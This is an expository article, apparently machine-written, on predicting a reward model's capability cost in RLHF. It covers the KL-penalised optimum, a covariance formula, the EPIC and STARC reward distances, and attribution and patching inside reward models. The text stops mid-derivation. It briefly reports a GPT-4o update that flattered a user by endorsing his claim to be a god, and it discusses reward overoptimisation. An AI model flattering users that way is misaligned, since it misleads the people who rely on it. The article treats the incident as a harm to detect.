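# Can a reward model's effect on a language model be predicted by inspecting the reward model alone?

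## What is a reward model, and what is its capability cost?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. They then train a language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits it with the success of ChatGPT and treats it as one part of a longer sequence of training stages that most leading models now go through.

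This kind of training changes how a model writes, and it can also change what the model can do. For example, a model that becomes friendlier may also become worse or better at arithmetic. If some of that change in ability follows from the reward model itself, someone who examined the reward model closely enough could predict it before training.

### From a preference to a number

Suppose a prompt asks for 15% of 80. One answer is just "12". The other shows the working under a bold heading and also arrives at 12. An annotator picks the longer one. The training data include the prompt, both answers and which one the annotator chose, but not the reason, which might have been the working, the heading or the length.

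To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the formula to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952, and its use in this two-step procedure to Christiano and colleagues in 2017. The probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

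$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model gives the longer answer 2.0 and the bare number 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% probability that the annotator prefers the longer answer. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. Here the annotator chose the longer answer, so this loss is 0.20. If the annotator had chosen the bare number, the loss would have been 1.70, and training would have pushed the two scores to change about four and a half times as strongly. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reproduce most of the labels, including whatever habits the annotators had.

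Adding ten points to both answers' scores doesn't change the probability that one is preferred over the other. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. Two reward models may also use different scales, so their raw scores may not be comparable.

The network that computes the score is a language model with a different final layer. An ordinary language model's final layer turns its internal state into one value for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, typically a weighted sum of the internal state at the answer's last token. The other layers come from an existing model. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI started from a model it had already tuned to follow instructions and trained it on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Lambert notes that developers usually go through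 the preference data only once, to avoid overfitting. A reward model therefore starts with a great deal learned from other text, which training on preferences then adjusts.

### Training against the score

The language model as it stands just before this stage is the base model. (Many papers use that name for a model fresh from pretraining on raw text; "pretrained model" is the clearer term for that.) While reinforcement learning is changing it, researchers call it the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, state the usual objective, which in slightly different symbols reads:

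$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{0}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π₀ the base model. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the base model. KL divergence measures that movement in nats. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the base model. If every answer the policy gives is twice as probable as it was under the base model, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The penalty grows steeply when the policy starts to favour answers that the base model would almost never produce.

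The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β lets the policy move further to increase reward. The objective has an exact solution, and much of the theory about predicting a reward model's effect relies on it. However, Lambert reports that many projects that train models to reason turn the penalty off.

Several algorithms optimize this objective with the same basic loop. The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of answers that score above some baseline and lowers it for those that score below.

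- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes its baseline from a second network that estimates future reward token by token, and it clips each update so that probabilities cannot jump too far at once.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without the second network: it samples several answers to a prompt and compares each with the average reward of the others.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each answer with the average of its group, divides by the group's standard deviation and keeps PPO's clipping.
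- Best-of-n changes no weights. It samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

The score does not have to come from a learned model. For a mathematics problem, a few lines of code can extract the final number from an answer, compare it with the known solution and return 1 or 0. For a programming task, the code can run a set of tests. Such a rule is also a reward function, and Lambert describes it as replacing the reward model in an otherwise very similar procedure. It is useful for testing whether a reward's effect can be predicted by inspection, because anyone can read it in full. If the same rule affects different language models differently, hidden weights in the reward function cannot be the explanation.

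### What "effect on performance" can mean

A claim that a reward model "improves" a language model may refer to any of four quantities, and they can move in different directions.

Proxy reward is the score that training optimises, so it normally goes up. Gold reward is a better measure of quality that stands in for what people want. Careful human judgement would be ideal, but it is expensive, so researchers often use stronger reward models instead. For example, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains policies against a small reward model that had learned from 3,000 preference pairs, and uses the average of two stronger reward models as gold. Overoptimisation begins when gold reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising.

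Accuracy measures whether answers are right, not how much a judge likes them. Researchers can measure it on the tasks used in training, such as mathematics problems after training on mathematics prompts, or on other tasks, such as reading comprehension after training on everyday conversation. A drop on a task outside training is easy to miss because neither the proxy reward nor the training prompts show it.

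The capability cost of a reward model is the fall in performance, on tasks people care about, that results from optimising a language model against it. The cost is negative if performance improves. Much of the literature calls this cost the alignment tax. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the tax as a gain in preference that comes with worse performance on other language tasks. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) measures it by applying RLHF to an instruction-tuned model and comparing the model before and after on question answering, scored by accuracy, and reading comprehension, scored by the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Because the comparison starts from the instruction-tuned model, it excludes damage from earlier stages of training.

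Optimisation may raise or lower a language model's capabilities. Lambert warns that heavy optimisation for chat can severely harm a model's mathematics or coding, but he also cites Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, which kept its broad abilities during reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone.

Small capability costs are also hard to distinguish from noise. Lambert reproduces figures from the developers of Olmo 3, another open model, who evaluated 14 models three times each. Repeated evaluations of the same model had an average standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point fall could therefore easily be chance on GPQA but would stand out on MMLU. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can also produce noticeably different models, which limits how precisely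 any forecast can predict the result of a single run.

A method may predict one of these quantities and miss the others. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) compared PPO runs against different reward models and had people and GPT-4 judge the results. The run with the highest average training reward, which used the reward model Beaver-7B, produced the worst final model, while the run with the lowest, which used Starling-7B, produced the best. Part of the explanation may be that raw scores from two reward models have no common zero, which is reason enough not to read a reward curve as a measure of quality. A perfect forecast of the reward curves would have ranked these two reward models in the wrong order, and it would not have predicted how training affected either language model's arithmetic.

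### Why forecast, and from what?

Measuring a reward model's effect by experiment takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that one reinforcement learning run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, even in research on modest models, and observe that teams therefore test most changes to a reward model on short runs or not at all. Large runs take far more. The developers of Olmo 3 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, produced Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing their best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. (That run used rules that check answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a learned reward.) Lambert estimates that developing the training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computation as the final runs.

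The other reason to inspect the reward model is that experiments reveal harm only after it has happened. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it so agreeable that it endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour by giving too much weight to sounding supportive and too little to being accurate. If such a bias is detectable in the reward model, inspection could in principle catch it before the reward model is used to train a language model.

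How much an inspector can hope to find depends on what they have in hand. Four levels of access cover the methods that researchers have tried:

1. **The reward model's weights.** The inspector can study its parameters and the internal directions that raise or lower the score, with no texts from any particular language model. This is static analysis.
2. **The reward model plus texts from anywhere.** The inspector can run it on published preference pairs, on other models' answers or on passages edited to differ in a single respect, and study the scores. This is scoring analysis.
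3. **Samples from the base model as well.** The scores now concern the answers from which training will actually start. Researchers call a measurement on-policy when it uses answers sampled from the very model in training. The forecasts of Wang and colleagues belong here: to predict how a policy will respond to an edited reward model, they need samples from that policy and the scores that the old and new reward models give them.
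4. **The base model's weights, or a short training run.** The inspector can compute how the first updates would change the model, or simply make them and watch.

"The reward model alone" means levels 1 and 2. Each further level provides more information and takes more resources to reach. A short training run is a small version of the experiment that the forecast was supposed to replace.

The first two levels are of practical interest because, as Razin and colleagues point out, a team can use a publicly available reward model instead of training one. The publisher cannot know which language models others will train against it, so the only warning it could give every user is one derived from the reward model alone. Such a warning would have to hold without knowledge of the base model, the prompts, β, the algorithm or the length of the run, all of which help determine the result. Razin and colleagues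 give a reason to doubt that this is always possible. They prove that the same reward model can separate one language model's answers clearly while giving another's nearly equal scores, and that training is very slow in the second case, however accurate the reward model is.

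## What does the theory say a prediction needs?

The training objective has an exact solution that separates the reward model's contribution to the final policy from the base model's. This solution also gives a simple formula for the change in any ability.

### The optimum

Take the training objective for a single prompt x. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it in a few lines. They begin by writing the reward and the KL penalty, with its coefficient β, as one average over the policy's answers:

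$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Then they define a new distribution. Multiply each answer's probability under the base model by exp(r/β), and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

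If we solve this definition for r and substitute it into the objective, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Therefore, π* is the only best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents, with a whole sequence of steps in place of a single answer.

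Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. The formula is still useful, because many questions about π* don't require Z(x).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution as an instance of Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. Similarly, if a positive medical test result is three times as likely in sick people as in healthy ones, it raises a 1% chance of illness to about 3% and a 50% chance to 75%. Knowing about the test is therefore not enough to calculate a patient's chance of being ill, because that also depends on their chance before the test.

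### What the reward model fixes, and what it leaves open

For two answers a and b to the same prompt, dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x):

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(b\mid x)}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of one answer over another by a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards and β. This factor is the same for every language model, and anyone who has the reward model can compute it for any pair of answers.

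In the earlier example about 15% of 80, the longer answer scored 1.5 points more than the bare number. With β = 1, the factor is exp(1.5), or about 4.5. If the base model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would give the longer one 82% of the time (counting only these two). But if the base model gave the bare number 99 times as often, the bare number would still be 22 times as common after training.

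If a reward model's scores r are finite, we cannot use the reward model alone to rule out any final policy π that gives every answer nonzero probability. A base model proportional to π·exp(−r/β) would become π after training, because training reweights the base model by exp(r/β), which cancels the factor exp(−r/β).

The reward model alone determines the optimal policy in one setting, when β is zero. Korbak and colleagues note that this policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several answers if they tie. Many projects that train models to reason do turn the penalty off, but training may not reach that optimum. The policy would have to find the best-scoring text among all possible texts, and training only reinforces answers that the policy actually samples. Also, a rule that gives 1 to every correct answer makes them all tie, so it doesn't determine how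 the model will write them.

### From odds to a change in ability

Let c(x, y) be a capability score, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. To see how training changes its average, write t for 1/β and treat the average under the optimal policy as a function of t:

$$m(t)=\frac{\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,c(x,y)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)}}{\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)}}$$

At t = 0 this is the base model's average. Differentiating the fraction gives the average of c·r minus the product of the averages of c and r, which is their covariance:

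$$m'(t)=\mathbb{E}_t[c\,r]-\mathbb{E}_t[c]\,\mathbb{E}_t[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_t(c,r)$$

The subscript t means that the averages are over the optimal policy at that value of t. For a small t, the slope hardly changes between 0 and t, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(c,r)}{\beta}$$

The covariance is positive if, among the base model's answers to the prompt, correct ones tend to get higher rewards than wrong ones, and negative if they tend to get lower rewards. To first order, the drop in capability that a reward model causes is minus this covariance divided by β. The formula requires both r and the base model's distribution over answers, and the reward model supplies only r.

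With many prompts, the right quantity is the within-prompt covariance, which Wang and colleagues compute for each prompt and then average. Pooling all the answers can give a badly wrong result. Suppose a language model always answers an easy question correctly, with a reward of 5, and always answers a hard question incorrectly, with a reward of 0. Training won't change its accuracy, because all the answers to each question get the same reward. Yet the pooled covariance is +1.25, which would wrongly imply a large gain.

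Reward variance, the spread of rewards over one language model's answers, limits the covariance in the formula, because the absolute value of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything a language model is likely to write, the first-order change in the language model's accuracy must be small, whether it is a loss or a gain.

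### Two language models and one reward

A small example shows how much the effect of a reward model can depend on the base model. Answers to a question are either correct or wrong, and either terse or polished. The reward model gives polished answers a higher reward, regardless of correctness, and β is set so that training multiplies the weight of a polished answer by 3. Two language models both start with 60% accuracy and give polished answers 40% of the time, but most of the polished answers are wrong in model 1 and correct in model 2.

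| Answer | Weight | Model 1 before | Model 1 after | Model 2 before | Model 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, terse | ×1 | 50% | 27.8% | 30% | 16.7% |
| Wrong, terse | ×1 | 10% | 5.6% | 30% | 16.7% |
| Correct, polished | ×3 | 10% | 16.7% | 30% | 50.0% |
| Wrong, polished | ×3 | 30% | 50.0% | 10% | 16.7% |
| **Accuracy** | | **60%** | **44.4%** | **60%** | **66.7%** |

Each value in the "after" columns is the starting probability times its weight, divided by the sum of these weighted probabilities, which is 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.8 for both models.

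Model 1 loses 15.6 points of accuracy and model 2 gains 6.7. Yet their reward distributions match both before and after training, with the share of polished answers rising from 40% to 66.7% in each. The final KL divergence is also the same, at about 0.145 nats. An engineer who looked only at average rewards and KL divergences could not tell the two runs apart, and nobody could tell from the reward model alone which language model would get worse.

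The covariance does differ between the two models. Let polish be 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a terse one. The covariance of correctness with polish is the share of answers that are both correct and polished, minus the share expected if the two were independent, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The actual share is 0.10 in model 1 and 0.30 in model 2, so the covariances are −0.14 and +0.06. Polish raises r/β by ln 3, about 1.10, so the formula gives predicted changes in the share of correct answers of −0.154 and +0.066. The true changes are −0.156 and +0.067.

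Such close agreement is partly luck, because the formula is a linear approximation that becomes less accurate as optimisation gets stronger. If training multiplied the weight of polish by 20 instead of 3, the formula would predict a loss of 41.9 points for model 1, but the true loss would be 30.9.

With more than two levels of reward, the effect on accuracy can change sign as optimization gets stronger. Suppose 50% of a model's answers have reward 0 and are correct 40% of the time, 49% have reward 1 and are correct 80% of the time, and 1% have reward 2 and are always wrong. The base model's accuracy is 59.2%, and the covariance between reward and correctness is positive. If each point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by 3, accuracy rises to 66.8%. If each point multiplies it by 100, the wrong answers with reward 2 become most of the output, and accuracy falls to 26.4%. The covariance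 measured on the base model gives the direction in which accuracy first moves, but stronger optimization may move accuracy the other way.

The reward model does limit the change. If no two answers differ in reward by more than R, training can't change the odds of a correct answer by more than a factor of exp(R/β). In the example with polish, the factor is 3, so any language model that starts at 60% must finish between 33.3% and 81.8%. The limit is useful when the factor is this small, but it can be far larger. Wang and colleagues train with β = 0.005 and rescale rewards to a standard deviation of about one. A gap of one standard deviation then gives a factor of exp(200), so the guaranteed range runs from almost 0% to almost 100%.

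### When the reward alone gives the sign

There is an exception when no answer to a prompt has a higher reward r but a lower capability score c than another answer to the same prompt. The covariance then cannot be negative for any base model.

The proof uses an identity. Razin and colleagues observe that reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers. The same is true of a covariance, with a product of two differences in place of the square:

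$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,r)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[(c(y)-c(y'))\,(r(y)-r(y'))\big]$$

Under the condition, the two differences never have opposite signs, so no pair contributes a negative amount. This holds for any distribution over answers, including the optimal policy at every value of t. The slope m′(t) is therefore never negative, so the capability can't fall at any strength of optimisation, even when the whole change is counted and not just its first-order part.

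In the simplest case, c is accuracy and r is a rule that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones on the same questions, so c and r are identical. At the optimum, this reward cannot lower any language model's accuracy on the questions it scores, but the size of the gain depends on the base model. If training triples the weight of correct answers, a model that starts at 60% accuracy reaches 81.8%, while one that starts at 1% reaches only 2.9%.

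The condition is also necessary. If a reward model scores even one wrong answer above a correct answer to the same prompt, a base model that almost always gave one of those two answers would lose accuracy. Learned reward models nearly always make some mistakes of this kind, so whether they raise or lower accuracy generally depends on how often the particular language model produces the answers they misrank.

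### Which changes to a reward matter

Two reward models can give very different scores and still lead to the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward does not change the optimal policy. If a reward model gives ten extra points to every answer to a polite question, each answer's weight and Z(x) grow by the same factor, which cancels. Someone inspecting a reward model can therefore ignore how its average score varies from prompt to prompt.

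The same argument works in reverse. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

so the base model and the optimal policy together reveal the reward, up to a function of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues use this to train a language model directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

Rescaling the reward changes the optimum if β stays fixed. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, which is why Korbak and colleagues can absorb β into the reward. In the example with polish, doubling the scores raises the factor from 3 to 9. Model 1 then finishes at 33.3% accuracy instead of 44.4%, and model 2 at 71.4% instead of 66.7%.

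A reward model's ranking of answers does not determine its effect. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank three answers the same way as scores of 0, 1 and 10, but the second set favours the top answer far more strongly. Razin and colleagues normalise rewards in their experiments to make different reward models comparable. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled answers, so the effective scale depends on the language model.

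### Distances between reward functions

A capability score, like a reward model, assigns numbers to answers, so one could measure the distance between the two. Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed distances between reward functions that require no training. They designed these more for robots and simulated mazes than for language models, but a small distance between a reward model and a capability score might still limit the harm.

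A good distance between reward functions has to count only differences that affect behaviour. The simplest approach, subtracting one function's values from the other's, doesn't do this. If the same reward is multiplied by a tiny positive number and by a tiny negative number, the two results are almost equal in value but reward opposite behaviour.

#### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It applies to rewards R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. For a language model, the state would be the text so far and the action would be the next token.

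EPIC begins by removing "potential shaping", which consists of bonuses for entering a state that the agent pays back on leaving it. Such bonuses never change which policy is best. EPIC replaces each reward function by a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and the capital letters inside the average are states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen collection of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

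$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for exactly opposed ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Regret here is the amount of reward A that an agent loses by following the best policy for reward B instead of the best policy for reward A:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

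K measures coverage. It must be large enough that, for every transition, K times the probability under the coverage distribution is at least the probability under either optimal policy. If those policies visit states that the coverage distribution almost never includes, K is very large and the bound is useless.

In a test where a point had to move around a wall to a goal, EPIC distances matched the results of training quite well. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced policies with returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced returns of −27 and −31. But Gleave and colleagues also built a reward called Mirage to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited state, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance was 0.017 when measured on random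 movements, smaller than that of any learned reward, yet the policy trained on it had a return of −30. When they added an expert's movements to the random ones, the distance rose to 0.40.

This failure matters for reward models because reinforcement learning can push a policy towards high-scoring texts that are missing from an inspector's collection. Adding very unusual texts to the collection creates a different problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's standardising step evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. For text, the step would combine unrelated beginnings and continuations, and a reward model's scores for such combinations may mean little.

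#### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance takes account of how the environment responds to actions. It removes potential shaping and any differences that leave the expected reward of every action unchanged, divides each reward by its size, and measures the distance between the results. The distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

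STARC's bound covers more than optimal policies. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's average total reward under two reward functions. If a change from policy π₁ to policy π₂ does not lower J₂, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\cdot\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

where U is a constant for the given environment and distance. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form: for any two reward functions, some pair of policies suffers a loss in proportion to the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, against 0.78 for EPIC.

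#### Why the bounds do not carry over directly

Scale is the clearest obstacle. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists changes of scale among those that preserve the best policy, which is correct for ordinary reinforcement learning. EPIC and STARC therefore assign a distance of zero to a reward and its double. With a KL penalty and a fixed β, however, doubling the reward took model 1 from 44.4% to 33.3%, so two rewards at zero distance can reduce capability by different amounts.

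EPIC's bound also compares policies that maximise only reward, whereas the KL-penalised optimum balances reward against closeness to the base model. Korbak and colleagues fold the penalty into the reward, but the new reward then contains the probabilities of both the base model and the policy itself, so the EPIC distance would no longer depend on the reward model alone.

STARC's upper bound does apply to the change from base model to trained policy, at least for answers of limited length, because training to the KL-penalised optimum never lowers the average reward below the base model's. With the capability score as R₁ and the reward model as R₂, the bound limits how much capability training can destroy. But the limit is the same for every base model, so in the example with polish it wouldn't distinguish model 1, which loses accuracy, from model 2, which gains it. The lower bound doesn't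 help either, because it guarantees only that the loss occurs for some pair of policies, and that pair may look nothing like a language model before and after training.

The same example shows that the EPIC distance can separate the two models only when the calculation includes samples from the base model. If we treat each whole answer as one action and give the four kinds of answer equal weight in the coverage distribution, the distance between correctness and polish is 0.71, as for any two uncorrelated rewards. If the coverage distribution instead consists of model 1's own answers, the distance is 0.89, and with model 2's answers it is 0.61. For a single step like this one, the distance computed on a model's own answers is a rescaled form of the covariance.

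### Two assumptions behind the formula

The formula with 1/β assumes that training reaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum may lie outside what a real network can represent, and most runs stop long before reaching it. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time for any fixed gain in reward grows as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so it is ten times as long when the variance is a thousand times smaller. When Wang and colleagues edited reward models partway through training, the policy's response levelled off at about half of what 1/β implies.

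The covariance remains useful early in training. If one small update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η·r), with η a step size, the average of c changes by about η·Cov(c, r). The same relation appears in evolutionary biology as the Price equation, in which a trait spreads according to its covariance with reproductive success. Here the size of the change depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, not on β. Its sign still depends on the covariance among the policy's current answers, so a forecaster has to measure the covariance again as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues found that such forecasts hold in real training over limited horizons.

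The derivation also assumes that prompts don't affect one another. Rafailov and colleagues let the policy's answer probabilities vary freely for each prompt, so each prompt has its own optimum, with its own Z(x). A real language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes its conversation friendlier can also change its arithmetic. The formula predicts no change on tasks that never appear among the training prompts, but researchers often measure the alignment tax on such tasks.

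## What do a reward model's weights and activations show?

A reward model's final layer typically computes the score as a weighted sum of h, the list of numbers that make up the network's internal state at the answer's last token, plus a constant:

$$r = w\cdot h + b$$

The weights w, called the reward head, stay fixed once training ends, and anyone who has the model's files can read them. They define a direction in the space of internal states. Moving the internal state h along w raises the score, moving it against w lowers the score, and moving it at right angles to w does not affect the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built an open-source library on the idea that w can serve as an axis for measuring everything that happens inside the model.

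On its own, w is not very informative. In a typical model with 8 billion parameters, it is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the list does not show which internal directions correspond to politeness or correct arithmetic. To find out, an inspector usually has to run text from any source through the model and record its activations, the values its internal units take.

### Dividing a score among the model's parts

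Reward models are transformers, and a transformer builds h by addition. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The final h is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and all these outputs. Multiplying every term by w splits the score in the same way:

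$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w\cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\big) + b$$

This is component attribution. A normalisation step just before the head complicates the equation slightly, and Nadaf treats it as part of w. For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and suppose component A adds (1.0, 2.0) to the stream and component B adds (1.6, −0.2). The total is (2.6, 1.8) and the score is 3.4. Component A contributes 2 × 1.0 − 2.0 = 0, and component B contributes all 3.4.

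The "reward lens" applies w to the running total after each layer instead of to each component's output. It shows how the gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt changes from layer to layer. Nadaf records the depth at which the gap first reaches half its final size.

He ran these tools on two open reward models built on Meta's Llama 3, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs for each from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, whether the pairs concerned helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM, it reached that point between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, with much more variation from pair to pair. In both models, attribution also placed the last MLP among the ten largest contributors for at least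 96% of pairs.

A reward model need not have a single axis. ArmoRM, for example, computes 19 separate scores, for qualities such as honesty and safety, and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. Nadaf uses the average of the 19 directions as w. This is an approximation, because the direction that raises the score may differ between prompts.

### Why the largest contributors may not matter most

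Attribution measures what each component adds directly to the score, while activation patching measures how the score changes when a component's output is replaced. Nadaf's version runs the model on the preferred answer, replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected answer, and recomputes the later layers. The fall in the score is the component's causal effect. Testing all 64 attention blocks and MLPs takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with about 10 seconds for attribution, so attribution would be a useful shortcut if it produced the same results.

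A component's contribution to the reward did not predict its causal effect. Nadaf ranked the components once by the size of their contribution and once by the size of their causal effect, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. This is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The mean correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. For a Skywork pair on helpfulness, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points of reward, by far the most, but patching it changed almost nothing. The first MLP contributed little, but patching it changed the score by 30.31 points.

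These averages come from only three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, which is much less data than the rest of the study uses. The six correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125. Four are negative, and three of those are statistically significant across the 64 components of a single pair. These results show that an inspector can't assume attribution finds the important components, but they are too few to show that large contributors tend to be unimportant.

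In the tiny example, the two measures can disagree if component B computes its output from what component A wrote earlier. A contributes nothing directly, but changing A's output changes B's, and the whole 3.4 may disappear. Early layers are in A's position, since everything later depends on them. Conversely, a late component may make a large contribution that other components would replace if it were missing. Such redundancy is common in language models. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), recent research emphasises that several distinct circuits, or groups of components, may produce the same behaviour.

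Part of the disagreement may come from how Nadaf set up the comparison. His attribution uses only the answer's last token, while his patching replaces a component's output at every token position that exists in both texts. Replacing the first MLP's output at all those positions is close to swapping the answer's words for others, except that the rest of the network still receives signals from the original words. The average score gap between Skywork's preferred and rejected helpfulness answers was 6.4 points, so a 30-point change suggests that patching put the network in a state that no real answer would produce. Nadaf acknowledges that patching can create unnatural activations, and the library includes a tool that flags them.

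### Measuring the direction of a concept

If a concept such as verbosity corresponds to a direction v inside the model, the angle between v and w shows whether the concept raises the score. Nadaf found such directions by comparing activations on texts that show a concept with activations on texts that don't. In Skywork, the directions for all six concepts he tried pointed partly along w. The cosine of the angle with w, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.34 for agreement, 0.32 for verbosity, 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging.

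Confidence and hedging both raise the score, which is odd because they are near opposites. The directions may share something that has little to do with their names, such as how full an answer is. In direct tests on text, Skywork's scores fell when Nadaf made answers several times longer with the same content, and when he replaced hedged wording with a confident tone. Someone who looked only at the angles would have expected both changes to raise the scores. Nadaf used only two or three pairs for each test, so the tests don't settle which reading is right.

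Nadaf also added each concept direction to the residual stream in varying amounts and measured the score. In Skywork, the score rose linearly with the amount added. However, each slope was about 2.9 times the corresponding cosine, so this experiment mostly repeats the cosine measurement and doesn't independently check that each direction represents the concept it is named after.

### Sparse autoencoders and the product w·d

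Finding a concept direction requires someone to think of the concept first, but sparse autoencoders find directions without a list of concepts. They address the problem of superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes as a network storing more features than it has neurons, in overlapping combinations. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things.

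A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an internal state from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \text{constant}$$

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how strongly the feature is active in a given text, which is zero for most features. Substituting this sum into the formula for the score gives

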